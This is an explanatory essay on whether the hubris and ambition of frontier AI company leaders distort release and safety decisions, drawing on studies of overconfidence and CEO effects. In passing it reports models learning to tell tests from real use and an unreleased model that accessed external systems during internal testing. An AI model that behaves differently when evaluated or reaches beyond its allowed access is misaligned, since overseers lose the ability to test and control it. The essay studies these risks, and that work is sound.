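# Executive hubris and personal ambition as a source of AI risk

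## What the claim is and the terms it needs

The claim is that hubris and personal ambition could lead the people who run AI companies to make bad safety decisions. A safety decision is a choice about whether to train, release, delay, restrict or test a model, or how much safety work to fund, when harm to others is at stake. A handful of executives make these decisions at a frontier AI company, meaning one that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most writing on AI risk explains bad safety decisions by market incentives, the pressure from customers, investors, rivals or pay that would act on anyone in the job. A personal motive, such as hubris or ambition, is an aim or bias particular to one leader, so its effect on the decision would change if someone else took over.

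### Where a leader's judgement enters

After testing their new models in 2025, several AI companies could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The companies released the models with additional safeguards. They could also have waited or limited access to vetted users.

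More testing reduces this doubt only so far. Models have become better at telling tests from real use, and a red team (a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses) may find nothing because it lacked time or access. At some point a person has to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues note that there is no established way to validate that decision before release.

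At OpenAI, the person or persons are at the top of the company. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations", and a board committee oversees the result. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group's advice can range from approving deployment to asking for further evaluation or stronger protections. A company can also use its latitude to slow down. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI began preparing another version of the framework in August 2026 and paused its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing.

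Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, splits a deployment decision into two parts: what the decision-makers believe about how the system will behave, and which costs and benefits they count. Leaders with the same test results can disagree about how dangerous the system is, or agree on the danger but disagree about what a launch is worth. Some of that worth may be a personal payoff, meaning the prestige, control or victory over a rival that a leader gains apart from anything the company gains.

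### Three kinds of overconfidence

Overconfidence acts on the beliefs. The word covers three errors, which Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), pulled apart:

- Overestimation is overrating one's own ability, performance, control or chance of success. A student who thinks he got five quiz questions right, and got three, has overestimated.
- Overplacement is overrating one's rank. A student who guesses that she came top, when half the class beat her, has overplaced herself.
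- Overprecision is too much certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers ask people for, say, the length of the Nile, together with a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. The ranges contain it less than half the time.

A leader weighing a release could make any one of these errors without the others. She might think her safeguards will stop 99% of misuse attempts when they will stop 80%. She might get that number right and still believe her safety team is the best in the industry when it is average. Or she might put the chance of serious misuse at between 1% and 2% when the evidence is compatible with anything from almost zero to 20%. In that last case, her middle guess may be reasonable, but she will see little point in another month of testing.

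It would be natural to assume that the errors travel together, and Moore and Healy found that they often do not. On hard tasks people overestimate how well they did and yet rank themselves below others. On easy tasks they underestimate their performance and rank themselves too high. The explanation needs no vanity at all. People have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everybody else's. After a quiz, a person's best guess at her own score is a weighted average,

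$$\text{guess} = \alpha m + (1-\alpha)\,y,$$

where $m$ is the score she expected beforehand, $y$ is her impression of how it went, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to the earlier expectation. Suppose she expected five out of ten and the quiz was so hard that she scored one. Her guess lands somewhere between one and five, which is too high. Her guess about other people stays closer still to five, because she has even less to go on, and so she concludes that she did worse than they did.

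If making an advanced AI model safe is a hard task, the same reasoning predicts that leaders will overrate their chance of success but not necessarily think themselves better than their rivals. "We can handle this" and "better us than them" would then be separate beliefs, and evidence that a leader holds one too strongly would not show the same of the other. This extrapolates from quiz-takers to executives and may not hold for them. Also, about three quarters of the older studies of overestimation asked people how sure they were of single answers, a design that cannot distinguish overestimation from overprecision.

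### Narcissism, hubris, ambition and status competition

Narcissism is a personality trait that combines a grand view of oneself with a need for admiration. People have it to varying degrees, and the term as used here is not a diagnosis. The need for admiration distinguishes it from overconfidence. For example, a leader might read the test results accurately but still prefer a spectacular public launch to a quiet trial with a few hundred users, because the launch will bring applause. Better information about the danger would not change her preference, because she already judges the danger accurately. The same leader might be drawn to a dramatic public pause if people admired that instead.

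Hubris is overconfidence joined to power and to contempt for correction. A junior engineer who is too sure of a safeguard is merely overconfident, because someone above him can say no. The word fits a chief executive who is equally sure, who has the authority to overrule the safety advisers, and who dismisses their objection unread because they have been wrong before. Such a person may care very little for applause, which is the difference from narcissism. (Some writers think that holding power brings the condition on, and call it hubris syndrome.)

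Ambition is the wish for achievement, power or fame, and it need not involve any mistake. A leader might correctly believe that releasing a system has a 2% chance of causing grave harm to strangers, listen carefully to every objection, and go ahead because success would make him the person who built it. Better information and more humility would not change his choice. He is weighing his own gain against harm that would fall largely on others.

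Status competition is rivalry over rank or recognition, where one person's gain is another's loss. It is more specific than ambition, because many ambitious people can succeed at once but only one can be first. A leader who was content to release in November might hurry after a particular rival announces an October launch. She may be competing for status, or she may be afraid of losing customers. Outsiders can seldom tell which, because they would need to know whether she would still have hurried if the order of release had no commercial effect.

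### Why the person at the top might matter

It is not obvious that an executive's hubris or ambition should affect what a large company does. Before the 1980s, most organisation theorists thought managers had little effect on outcomes, because inertia and outside pressures left them few real choices. Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason argued the opposite in 1984. Their upper echelons theory holds that top executives see their situations through what Hambrick (2016), in *Upper Echelons Theory*, calls "highly personalized lenses", and that a company's strategy reflects those lenses.

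*Upper Echelons Theory* (Bekos and Chari, 2026) describes how executives filter information. A strategic situation contains more information than anyone can take in, so executives look at only part of it, notice only some of that part, and interpret what they notice through their experience and values. For example, a chief executive deciding on a release might receive a long file of test reports, read only the summary, focus on the sentence saying that the testers could not rule out a danger, and take it to mean that they found none. Another might read the same sentence as a warning. Heavy job demands should make this filtering worse, since executives under time pressure rely more on mental shortcuts and their own dispositions.

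The theory has a well-known weakness in measurement. Chief executives rarely take personality tests for researchers, so most researchers use age, education and career history as proxies and do not observe the psychological process itself. Hambrick and Mason also expected the whole top team to predict a company's choices better than the chief executive alone, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring an AI company's conduct from the character of one famous person.

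In 1987, Hambrick and Sydney Finkelstein added the condition that leaders' traits show up in what a company does only where the leaders have managerial discretion, meaning freedom to act on personal judgement. *Managerial Discretion* (Wangrow, Schepker and Barker, 2015) traces this freedom to the industry, the organisation and the manager. Growing markets, unpredictable demand and products that differ widely between competitors increase discretion. Regulation and powerful suppliers, buyers or competitors reduce it. Leaders have less discretion in older and larger companies and where colleagues are entrenched, and more where the company has spare cash and talent. Managers who tolerate ambiguity and have a secure base of power also have more discretion.

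The evidence broadly fits. Bekos and Chari cite studies in which executives' characteristics had more influence in the computer industry than in natural gas, and more in the United States than in Japan. But Wangrow and colleagues reviewed more than 500 articles and found that many mentioned discretion only as a convenient framing and few had tried to validate the concept. Most researchers measured discretion by industry and gave less attention to the company or the person, so "high-discretion industry" is a rough label.

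Leaders of frontier AI companies probably have a lot of discretion, though not over everything. The companies are mostly young, their market is growing fast, and most of their risk management is still voluntary. Some also have founder control, in which voting or appointment rights let founders outvote other shareholders. But competition is fierce, and training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so leaders depend on whoever supplies the money and computing power. A chief executive may be fairly free to choose a release date but much less free to decide whether the company keeps building larger models.

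### The claim as four premises

With these terms the claim comes to four premises:

1. The leaders of frontier AI companies differ, from each other and from the people who might replace them, in their personal motives.
2. They have discretion over safety decisions.
3. Their motives change some of those decisions, beyond what market incentives would have produced anyway.
4. Some structures can check the effect, such as boards, outside audits, and dissent channels (formal routes by which staff can take an objection past their own managers).

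A leader's vanity can affect AI risk only if the leader has discretion. If leaders have discretion but their traits have no effect beyond that of market pressure, it would be a mistake to blame them, since anyone in the job would have done the same. The premise that their traits have a further effect is the hardest to establish, because a leader who hurries to beat a personal enemy may release a system on the same day as one who hurries to keep customers. To tell the two apart, researchers need methods such as comparing a company before and after a change of leader. The premise about checks is independent of the others. If it were false, the danger could be just as real, but less could be done about it.

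The premises can hold even if personal motives sometimes reduce risk. An executive who wants to be remembered as the responsible one, for example, could choose a delay that no investor wanted. The claim also faces a difficulty if only extremely ambitious people ever rise to run such companies, because replacing one with another would then change little and ambition would start to look like a feature of the job.

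### Personal motives in the literature on AI risk

Writers on AI risk have mostly emphasized causes other than executive hubris and ambition. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, sorts the challenges of managing risk into four categories: gaps in scientific understanding, information that developers have and outsiders lack, market failures, and problems of institutions and coordination. Leaders' motives are not among them. The discussion of market failures concerns companies that do not bear the full cost of harm to third parties, and companies that lose market share if they delay a release for more testing. This account does not depend on whether a chief executive is cautious or reckless, since both would face the same pressure.

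*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the largest catalogue of AI risks, has a similar gap. It sorts 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks into 24 subdomains. These include the concentration of power, competitive dynamics and governance failure, but none covers the motives of the people in charge. A second classification, by cause, attributes 38% of the risks to human decisions and 42% to AI systems. It also marks 35% as intentional, meaning that they are an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, but does not record whose goal or what it was. A release rushed out to humiliate a rival could therefore receive the same codes as one rushed out to save a contract.

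The missing category may not mean much, because Slattery and colleagues left out documents that discuss sources of risk in very abstract terms, and those are the documents likely to discuss executives' motives.

Two works do mention such motives. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, ask why developers are racing towards AI agents more capable than humans without enough regard for the danger. They first discuss competition, profit and national security, using the Cuban Missile Crisis as a parallel. They then suggest that motivated reasoning, the habit of reaching conclusions that suit one's interests, may blind people to the risks, and that those interests "could also stem from a positive self-image or from a desire for power". They give this suggestion a few sentences and support it with a 1990 psychology paper on motivated reasoning in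 general, which is not evidence about AI executives.

Carlsmith lists power "for themselves" and prestige among the factors that might encourage decision-makers to deploy a dangerous system, alongside profit and the need to keep up with a competitor. In a footnote, he answers the objection that nobody would knowingly risk a catastrophe that could kill them too. Many people have risked their lives for personal power or glory, so fear of death is not a reliable deterrent. For simplicity, however, he treats the decision-makers in each organisation as a single unit, so he does not address how much difference a particular leader makes.

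Carlsmith does allow for differences between organisations. As more of them become able to build dangerous systems, it becomes more likely that at least one is overconfident about safety, or cares more about individual power than about the harm it might do. He compares this to the winner's curse, the tendency of an auction to go to the bidder who most overestimates the value of the prize. If leaders differ in this way, the typical leader could be well calibrated and careful and the danger would remain, as long as the least careful one is free to act. He says that whether this happens is an empirical question. Drug companies also compete to be first, and that has not obviously driven safety standards steadily down, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces have kept them high enough.

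## Telling a leader's motives apart from market pressure

A simple rule helps to separate a leader's motives from market pressure. Suppose that a leader releases a model if

$$M + S > pL,$$

where $M$ is the company's gain from the release, $S$ is the leader's personal payoff, $p$ is the leader's own estimate of the chance of a disaster, and $L$ is the loss that the leader counts if the disaster happens. Real executives don't write down four numbers, and the rule leaves out options such as a delay or a limited trial.

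Let the company's gain be 1 and the loss 50, in any unit, and let the true chance of disaster be 4%. The expected loss is then 0.04 × 50 = 2, which is twice the company's gain, so a leader who has an accurate estimate and no personal payoff holds the model back. Any one of three changes leads to release instead:

| Leader | $M$ | $S$ | Estimated $p$ | $M + S$ | $pL$ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
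| Accurate, no personal payoff | 1 | 0 | 4% | 1 | 2 | Hold |
| Overconfident | 1 | 0 | 1.5% | 1 | 0.75 | Release |
| Ambitious | 1 | 1.5 | 4% | 2.5 | 2 | Release |
| Under more market pressure | 2.5 | 0 | 4% | 2.5 | 2 | Release |

Market incentives, including pay such as stock options, affect $M$, and overconfidence affects $p$. Ambition, the desire for applause and the desire to beat a rival all affect $S$. This term is negative for a leader who would gain more prestige from a delay.

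With these numbers, a leader's character matters only in fairly close calls. If the company stood to gain 20 from the release, the accurate leader would release too, and replacing anyone would change nothing. If the company's gain were 1 but the true chance of disaster were 40%, a leader with an accurate estimate would need a personal payoff above 19 to go ahead. Small distortions can also combine. Neither an estimate of 3% nor a personal payoff of 0.6 would cause a release by itself, but a leader with both would release, because the combined gain of 1.6 would exceed the expected loss of 1.5.

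The loss $L$ is harder to assign. A leader who counts only the harm to the company might set it at 20, which makes the expected loss 0.8 and leads to release. Leaving out the harm to others could reflect a market failure or that leader's own indifference.

### The counterfactual test

To test whether a personal motive affected a decision to release a model, one would replace the leader, keep the company and market the same, and see whether the decision changed. If almost any replacement would also have released the model, market incentives are enough to explain the release. If most would have held it back, something about the leader made the difference.

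Even if the test shows that the leader made a difference, the reason may not be a motive, since leaders also differ in skill and knowledge. The test also doesn't rule out the market as a cause. The ambitious leader in the table would hold the model back if the company had nothing to gain, because a personal payoff of 1.5 is less than the expected loss of 2. The release therefore depended on both the leader's ambition and the market incentive, and it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause.

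Nobody can rerun a real decision with a different person in charge, so researchers look for situations that come close.

One approach is to follow managers who change jobs. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tracked slightly over 500 top managers who had spent at least three years at each of two or more large American companies between 1969 and 1999. They predicted each company's policies from its usual behaviour, the year and its finances, then checked whether the unpredicted part moved with the manager. If a company makes unusually many acquisitions while a certain executive is there, and her next company does the same, they infer that she favours acquisitions. Adding the managers raised the share of variation in acquisitions that the model explained from 25% to 36%. For investment, which company circumstances already explained very well, the share rose from 91% to 96%.

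However, companies don't hire executives at random, and Bertrand and Schoar say they are not estimating a causal effect. A manager who likes acquisitions may impose that preference on a company whose board is too weak to stop her. Or the board may want acquisitions and hire someone known for making them, in which case the company chose its policy before she arrived.

The statistics may also be unreliable. *Revisiting Managerial "Style"* (Jarosiewicz and Ross, 2023) repeated the analysis and mostly got weaker results. It then assigned managers at random to companies where they had never worked, and these invented careers explained company policy about as well as the real ones. A model with hundreds of separate terms for individual managers can apparently produce "styles" from noise, which is a serious problem for this line of research.

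Another approach is to look at departures that no board planned. In *Managers Who Lack Style*, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2011) used a panel of 8,615 companies to study what happened after chief executives left because of death, ill health or, in some of the analysis, ordinary retirement. They found no significant evidence of unusual changes in growth, investment, debt or profitability. In the published version, *Managers with and without Style* (2013), they found unusually large policy changes after other departures, where the company's own situation may have prompted the change of leader. The changes were larger where the board probably had more candidates to choose from. They interpret these results to mean that leaders' styles do affect policy, and that boards anticipate this when they choose a leader.

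Finding no change in a company's policies after its chief executive dies is some of the best evidence against the idea that companies change course sharply with their leaders' personalities. But it does not show what a very different leader would have done. Although death may remove a chief executive at random, the board still picks the successor, and a board that liked the old policies will probably look for someone similar.

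Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, avoided the problem of successors by studying chief executives who went into hospital. They matched hospital records to 12,753 Danish companies between 1996 and 2012. A ten-day stay reduced operating profitability by 5.8% of its average level, and investment fell too. When other senior managers went into hospital, the effect was about half as large. Because a failing company might make its chief executive ill, the researchers repeated the analysis using only illnesses that doctors do not consider stress-related, and the result held. In an earlier working paper, Bennedsen and colleagues found that profitability also fell around the deaths of chief executives and of their relatives, but not around the deaths of board members.

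The companies in the study were mostly small or medium-sized, but some of the details are relevant to AI companies. The effect was larger in fast-growing markets, in industries with highly educated staff, and in companies with concentrated power, such as family firms and firms without a board. However, the study measures the value of having the chief executive at work. A company can suffer when a capable leader is away even if every capable leader would have made the same decisions.

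To isolate motives, it is more useful to study leaders who stay in the job while something in their private lives changes. *Reductions in CEO Career Horizons and Corporate Policies* (Aktas, Boone and colleagues, 2019) examines chief executives who had been diagnosed with a serious illness, or whose close relative had fallen ill or died. Such events plausibly shorten the time a person expects to stay in the job. While these executives were still in office, their companies spent less on research and equipment and paid out more cash to shareholders. The company and its market had not changed, so the leaders' private circumstances seem to have affected how much their companies invested in the future. Grief and exhaustion could explain part of this, as could a board preparing for a succession.

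*Shaped by Their Daughters* (Henrik Cronqvist and Frank Yu, 2017) uses an even more private fact, whether the chief executive had a daughter, to compare large American companies. Companies led by parents of daughters scored about 9% higher on ratings of social responsibility. Boards presumably do not choose chief executives by the sex of their children, and among parents with the same number of children, having a daughter is close to chance, so market pressure is an unlikely explanation. If the result is right, having a daughter probably changes how much a leader cares about other people, which would raise $L$ in the decision rule. But such ratings mostly reflect ordinary company policies, and a leader who improves parental leave might be no more careful about a rare disaster.

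### How much depends on the chief executive

In a larger literature, researchers try to express the importance of chief executives as a single number, called the CEO effect. They take the variation in profitability across companies and years, subtract what the year, the industry and the company explain, and estimate what share of the rest is associated with the chief executive.

In *Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?*, Quigley and Hambrick (2015) estimated how much of the variation in company performance was associated with individual chief executives, using data on 1,015 American companies and 2,732 chief executives. For return on assets, the share rose from 7.8% in 1950–1969 to 15.7% in 1990–2009. A second statistical method showed a rise from 13.8% to 22.9%. Over the same decades, a company's industry came to account for much less of the variation.

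Markus Fitza had already argued in 2014 that most of this effect was luck. He measured a CEO effect of 17.7% in real data, then replaced the profits with random numbers and still measured 13.3%. Researchers typically observe a chief executive for only five or six years, and the average of five random numbers is rarely exactly zero, so some executives will look talented and others incompetent by chance. Subtracting the luck left an effect of about 4% to 5%.

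Quigley and Graffin (2017) replied in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* that a standard correction for the number of variables reduces the CEO effect to zero in random data but leaves 13% in the real data. With their preferred method, the effect was about 22% in real profits and 0.1% in random numbers. Fitza (2017) answered in *How Much Do CEOs Really Matter?* that, under more realistic assumptions about how chance works, the effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whatever the method.

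Random numbers that differ from year to year are a poor model of business luck, because a lucky patent or a lost lawsuit can change profits for several years in a row. If those years fall within one CEO's tenure, the luck will show up in the statistics as an effect of that CEO. But a small CEO effect on profit would not show that leaders have little influence on safety decisions, because profit depends on many things no leader controls, whereas a few people decide whether to release a model.

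Wernicke, Sajko and Boone (2022) make a similar argument in *How Much Influence Do CEOs Have on Company Actions and Outcomes?*, so they measure what companies do, using ratings of social responsibility that cover products, employees, the environment and human rights. Their main estimate is that chief executives account for about 30% of the variation in these ratings, but the estimate depends heavily on the method. Following managers between companies gave only 6.8%, from a sample of just 48 executives, and two other common methods gave 12.7% and 22.3%.

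The 30% comes from comparing each leader with the situation they inherited, whereas older methods use the company's long-run average. Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023) tested this technique on a larger sample of American companies. They also found a large CEO effect, but it shrank markedly when they corrected for the number of variables, and the results were sensitive to the sample. Wernicke and colleagues had already applied that correction, so sensitivity to the sample is the more serious concern for their figure.

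In the study's 359 successions that followed a death, a health problem or an ordinary retirement, the CEO effect was 26.9%, close to the figure for all successions. This makes it less likely that boards were simply changing the leader and the policy together. The effect was somewhat larger in industries that give leaders more discretion, 32.7% against 27.0%. It was smallest, at 21.2%, for ratings of harmful or irresponsible conduct, which a dangerous AI release resembles more than it resembles a charitable programme. The industry mattered more for those ratings.

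Together, these studies make it likely that who leads a company affects what it does, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. They also provide little evidence about what causes it. A CEO effect of 30% could come from vanity, skill, or sincere differences of opinion about what a company owes to others.

### Market pressure and pay can harm safety by themselves

The opposite experiment would keep the leader and change the pressure. Publicly traded companies regularly go through something like this, because analysts forecast their earnings and investors punish those that fall short. For example, eBay's share price fell 22% after the company missed a quarterly forecast by a penny, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

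Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety*, asked whether this pressure gets workers hurt. When a company exactly meets or barely beats its forecast, its managers may well have strained to do so. Caskey and Ozel compared injury rates at these companies with rates at those that missed the forecast or beat it comfortably. Their sample contained 868 companies and more than 35,000 yearly reports from individual workplaces, according to UCLA Anderson Review. They left out companies in regulated industries.

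According to OHS Insider, about one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or just beat their forecasts, compared with about one in 27 at the others. After controlling for other differences, injury rates were still 5% to 15% higher in periods when a company met or just beat its forecast. Caskey and Ozel linked the extra injuries to heavier workloads and to unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which managers can reduce without stopping production. Testing and safety research at an AI company could be vulnerable in the same way before an important launch or funding round.

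The comparison does not isolate market pressure perfectly. Investors create the pressure, but managers choose how hard to try to meet the forecast, and one who hates to miss a target in public may make deeper cuts than one who minds less. Attention from financial markets may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, especially where internal governance is weak, apparently because the analysts act as outside monitors.

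Pay can have a similar effect. A stock option lets an executive gain if the share price rises and lose nothing if it falls, so it rewards attention to success more than attention to failure. Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak examined product recalls in *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (2015). Companies that gave their chief executives more of their pay in options were more likely to have product safety problems, and had more of them. The link was weaker for founders and long-serving executives. This suggests that the same incentive affects different leaders differently, which makes it hard to separate the effects of incentives from those of personality. Founders may be less sensitive to pay, but this doesn't imply that they are more careful overall.

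Market incentives can lead to unsafe decisions even when a leader is not hubristic. Anyone who blames a particular decision on a leader's character therefore has to show that market pressure alone would not have produced it.

### Would the market only choose another leader like this one?

One could accept that leaders affect decisions and still argue that their overconfidence and ambition are part of how market pressure works, rather than a separate source of risk. On this view, markets select confident and ambitious people to run companies. If a cautious chief executive held back a product and fell behind competitors, investors would soon replace them with someone bolder.

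There is a good theoretical reason to expect some selection for overconfidence. Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor, in *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance* (2008), model promotion as a tournament in which managers competing for the top job each choose how risky a project to run, and the board promotes the one with the best result. Overconfident managers underestimate their projects' risk, so they take more of it, which makes them more likely to have spectacular results.

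A simplified example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose four careful managers each run a project that gains or loses 1 on a coin toss, and one bold manager runs a project that gains or loses 3. All five projects are worth the same on average. The bold manager comes first whenever his coin lands heads, so he gets the job half the time, compared with one time in five if all the managers had an equal chance. When it lands tails he comes last, but the tournament doesn't penalize last place more than any other loss. If three managers out of ten are bold, one of the bold ones wins seven times in eight.

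In Goel and Thakor's model, a board can have good reason to choose a moderately overconfident chief executive. A rational chief executive who dislikes risk will turn down some gambles that shareholders would like to take, and moderate overconfidence corrects for this. Too much overconfidence destroys value. But the argument covers only shareholders' interests, and a gamble that suits them may still be bad for people outside the company who would bear the harm.

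*Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection* (Banerjee, Dai and colleagues, 2014) tested whether companies promote overconfident people. It studied the roughly 1,900 insider promotions among 3,188 changes of chief executive at American companies between 1994 and 2011. It judged confidence by whether executives held on to valuable stock options they could have cashed in. With about four candidates for each job, a typical candidate had a 25% chance of promotion, while one whose confidence was one standard deviation higher had a chance of nearly 30%.

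This supports the objection, but the selection effect is small. If each standard deviation of confidence adds about 4.6 percentage points to a 25% chance of winning, the average winner is about 0.18 standard deviations more confident than the average candidate (0.046 ÷ 0.25). Winners would still vary in confidence almost as much as candidates do. The effect could accumulate over a career, with five such promotions adding nearly one standard deviation. Even then, a board that wanted an unusually cautious chief executive could probably find one.

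Selection may also favor confidence only up to a point. Banerjee and colleagues found signs that very high confidence reduces the chance of promotion, and they cite earlier work in which highly overconfident chief executives faced a greater risk of dismissal. Appointing a confident chief executive made no significant difference to company value on average, although large, low-risk companies did gain. Boards with busy or well-protected directors were more likely to appoint overconfident people, which looks more like a result of weak oversight than of market discipline.

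It is unclear how far these findings apply to frontier AI companies. The preference for confident executives was strongest at large, slow-growing, low-risk companies, perhaps because their boards wanted change. Frontier AI companies are already growing fast and taking large risks. The study also covers only insiders promoted by a board, not founders. Founders have to persuade investors and staff to bet on something that doesn't exist yet, which might favour overconfidence even more strongly than board promotion does.

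### If selection is granted

If selection were perfect and everyone who could plausibly run a frontier AI company were equally overconfident, no leader would have a personal motive under the counterfactual test.

But the overconfidence would remain, and it would still matter for deciding what to do about the danger. If a new liability law set the loss that the leaders in the table count, the accurate leader, with a company gain of 1 and an estimate of 4%, would hold the model back once the loss exceeded 25. The overconfident leader, with an estimate of 1.5%, would do so only above about 67, since he expects to escape the penalty. The ambitious leader would do so only above 62.5. Lawmakers who assumed that market pressure was the only problem would set the penalty much too low to deter the overconfident leader or the ambitious one.

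If outside testers could convince the overconfident leader that the chance of disaster was 4%, she would hold the model back without any new penalty, but the ambitious leader would still release it. So it can be useful to distinguish the motives even when nobody can tell which one a particular leader has.

In practice selection is partial, and leaders who look alike to a board may still act differently. In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos model how this can happen when managers have limited attention and choose where to focus it. Their model implies that in complex environments these choices magnify small differences in expertise, so similar people can run their companies very differently, while in simpler environments the choices even those differences out. For example, a chief executive who began as an engineer might focus on different parts of a test report than one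 who began in sales.

The threat of replacement also has limits. It is weaker where founder control prevents investors from removing a leader, although customers and staff can still leave. A board may also need months to conclude that a chief executive is too cautious, and by then that person may have made several safety decisions. Similarly, the market might eventually punish a reckless chief executive, but only after the system has been released.

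## Overconfidence and underrated danger

An overconfident leader can have the same goals as a careful one and still release a dangerous model, because she underestimates the chance of a disaster. She often also collects less evidence before deciding.

### From confidence to a release

A leader who overestimates her safeguards will underestimate the risk of harm. If she believes they stop 99% of misuse attempts when they stop 80%, she expects one attempt in a hundred to get through, but one in five does. If every attempt that gets through is equally likely to do damage, she underrates the danger by a factor of 20.

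Executives may be especially prone to overconfidence. *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2005) draws on psychological research that traces overconfidence to a feeling of control, a strong commitment to a good outcome, and a lack of clear standards for comparing one's ability with other people's. A chief executive who picked a project herself, and whose wealth and reputation depend on it, meets all three conditions. Experience may not correct her overconfidence, because people tend to credit their successes to skill and blame their failures on bad luck.

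Overprecision has a different effect. Suppose two leaders both put the chance of disaster at 1.5%. With the earlier figures, a gain of 1 from the release and a loss of 50 from a disaster, releasing is worthwhile if that chance is below 2%. The first leader is sure that the chance is between 1% and 2%. The second thinks there are four chances in five that it is 0.25% and one in five that it is 6.5%, which also averages 1.5%. Without more information, both would release, expecting a net gain of 0.25.

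Suppose the safety team offers to run a test to reveal the true figure. The second leader expects a four in five chance of a reassuring result, in which case she would release the model for a net gain of 0.875. Otherwise she would hold it back and gain nothing. Her expected gain is 0.7 with the test and 0.25 without it, so the test is worth up to 0.45 to her, almost half of what the company stands to gain from the release. The test is worth nothing to the first leader, because no result she considers possible would change her decision.

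Overprecision alone doesn't favour release. A leader who was sure that the risk lay between 3% and 4% would hold the model back, and would refuse a test that might have cleared it. The danger comes from combining a low estimate with a narrow range. This combination may also be hard to correct, since a leader who skips tests is less likely to find out that she was wrong. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) reviews work by psychologists who found that overconfident people search too little for information and discount advice.

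### Measuring overconfidence through stock options

Researchers usually have to infer overconfidence, most often from what executives do with their stock options. An option gives its holder the right to buy company shares at a fixed price, usually for ten years. Once the share price has risen well above that price, the holder can buy the shares, sell them and keep the difference. A chief executive has good reason to do this early, because her pay, savings and reputation already depend on one company. Some keep their options anyway, which Malmendier and Tate interpret as a sign that these executives overrate how well the company will do under their leadership.

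Their data covered 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. One measure, Longholder, identifies chief executives who kept an option into its final year at least once, as 85 of 661 did in the 2005 study. Another, Holder 67, identifies those who still held options with five years left even though the share price had risen by at least 67%.

Investment tracked available cash more closely at companies whose chief executives were late to exercise their stock options. Malmendier and Tate argue that these leaders overrate their own projects and think investors undervalue the company, so they spend freely when they have cash and are reluctant to sell new shares when they don't. This reluctance would do little to restrain a company that investors value very highly.

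In *Who Makes Acquisitions?* (2007), the same researchers found that late exercisers had 65% higher odds of making an acquisition in a given year. They made at least one acquisition in 16% of their years in the sample, compared with 11% for other chief executives. Investors also reacted worse to their deals, with the buyer's shares falling an average of 0.90% over the three days around the announcement, compared with 0.12% for other chief executives' deals.

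Malmendier and Tate tested several other reasons a leader might hold an option. If late exercisers had inside information, they should have profited from waiting, but on average they would have done at least as well by exercising earlier and buying an index fund. If they simply liked risk, it is unclear why they would prefer to pay for acquisitions in cash. Empire-building, which is close to what this account calls ambition, also fits poorly. A leader who knowingly wastes shareholders' money on a bigger company should want to own less of it, but these leaders risked their own money on their own judgement.

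The options measure captures overestimation but largely misses overprecision. An option is worth more when the share price might move a long way, so an overprecise executive, who underrates the uncertainty, would value the option less and might exercise it sooner. A leader who is too certain to see any point in another month of testing could therefore not show up as overconfident in the options data.

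### Press portrayals and forecasts

Malmendier and Tate also tried a measure that does not depend on options. They searched five leading business publications for articles that described a chief executive as "confident" or "optimistic", and compared their number with the number of articles that used words such as "cautious", "reliable" or "frugal". They counted only articles published before a leader's first deal, because an acquisition might itself lead journalists to call the buyer confident. Leaders with more confident than cautious mentions had 1.8 times the odds of making a first acquisition, or 2.5 times after controls for age, education and job titles.

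The press measure and the Longholder measure point in the same direction, but their correlation is only 0.1. This may be partly because the chief executive was the one expressing confidence in 55% of the "confident" articles. Leaders have to reassure investors and staff, so some of those the press measure classifies as overconfident may have serious doubts in private. This is a particular problem when judging the leaders of AI companies by their interviews.

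*Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, measured executives' overprecision using ten years of quarterly surveys, mostly of chief financial officers. Each respondent predicted the American stock market's return over the next year and gave a range that should contain the actual return 80% of the time. Across more than 13,300 forecasts, the actual return fell within the range only 36% of the time. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of actual yearly returns spanned 42.2 points.

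Executives who forecast the stock market within narrow ranges also gave narrow ranges for their own companies' projects. Their companies tended to invest more and carry more debt, and investment rose in the years after a finance chief who gave narrow ranges arrived. Ben-David and colleagues say they cannot show that this overprecision caused the differences. Usually only 5% to 8% of the executives they contacted replied, so the respondents may not have been typical.

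The same group later studied whether finance chiefs learn from being wrong. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (2020), by Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, reports that respondents' average forecast was about 5%, almost exactly the average return. The respondents were far too sure of their forecasts, though not optimistic on average. After 2011, their ranges contained the actual return only 24% of the time. Executives whose range had missed widened the next one by just 2 percentage points, from a starting width of about 12, and by the ninth miss they had stopped widening it.

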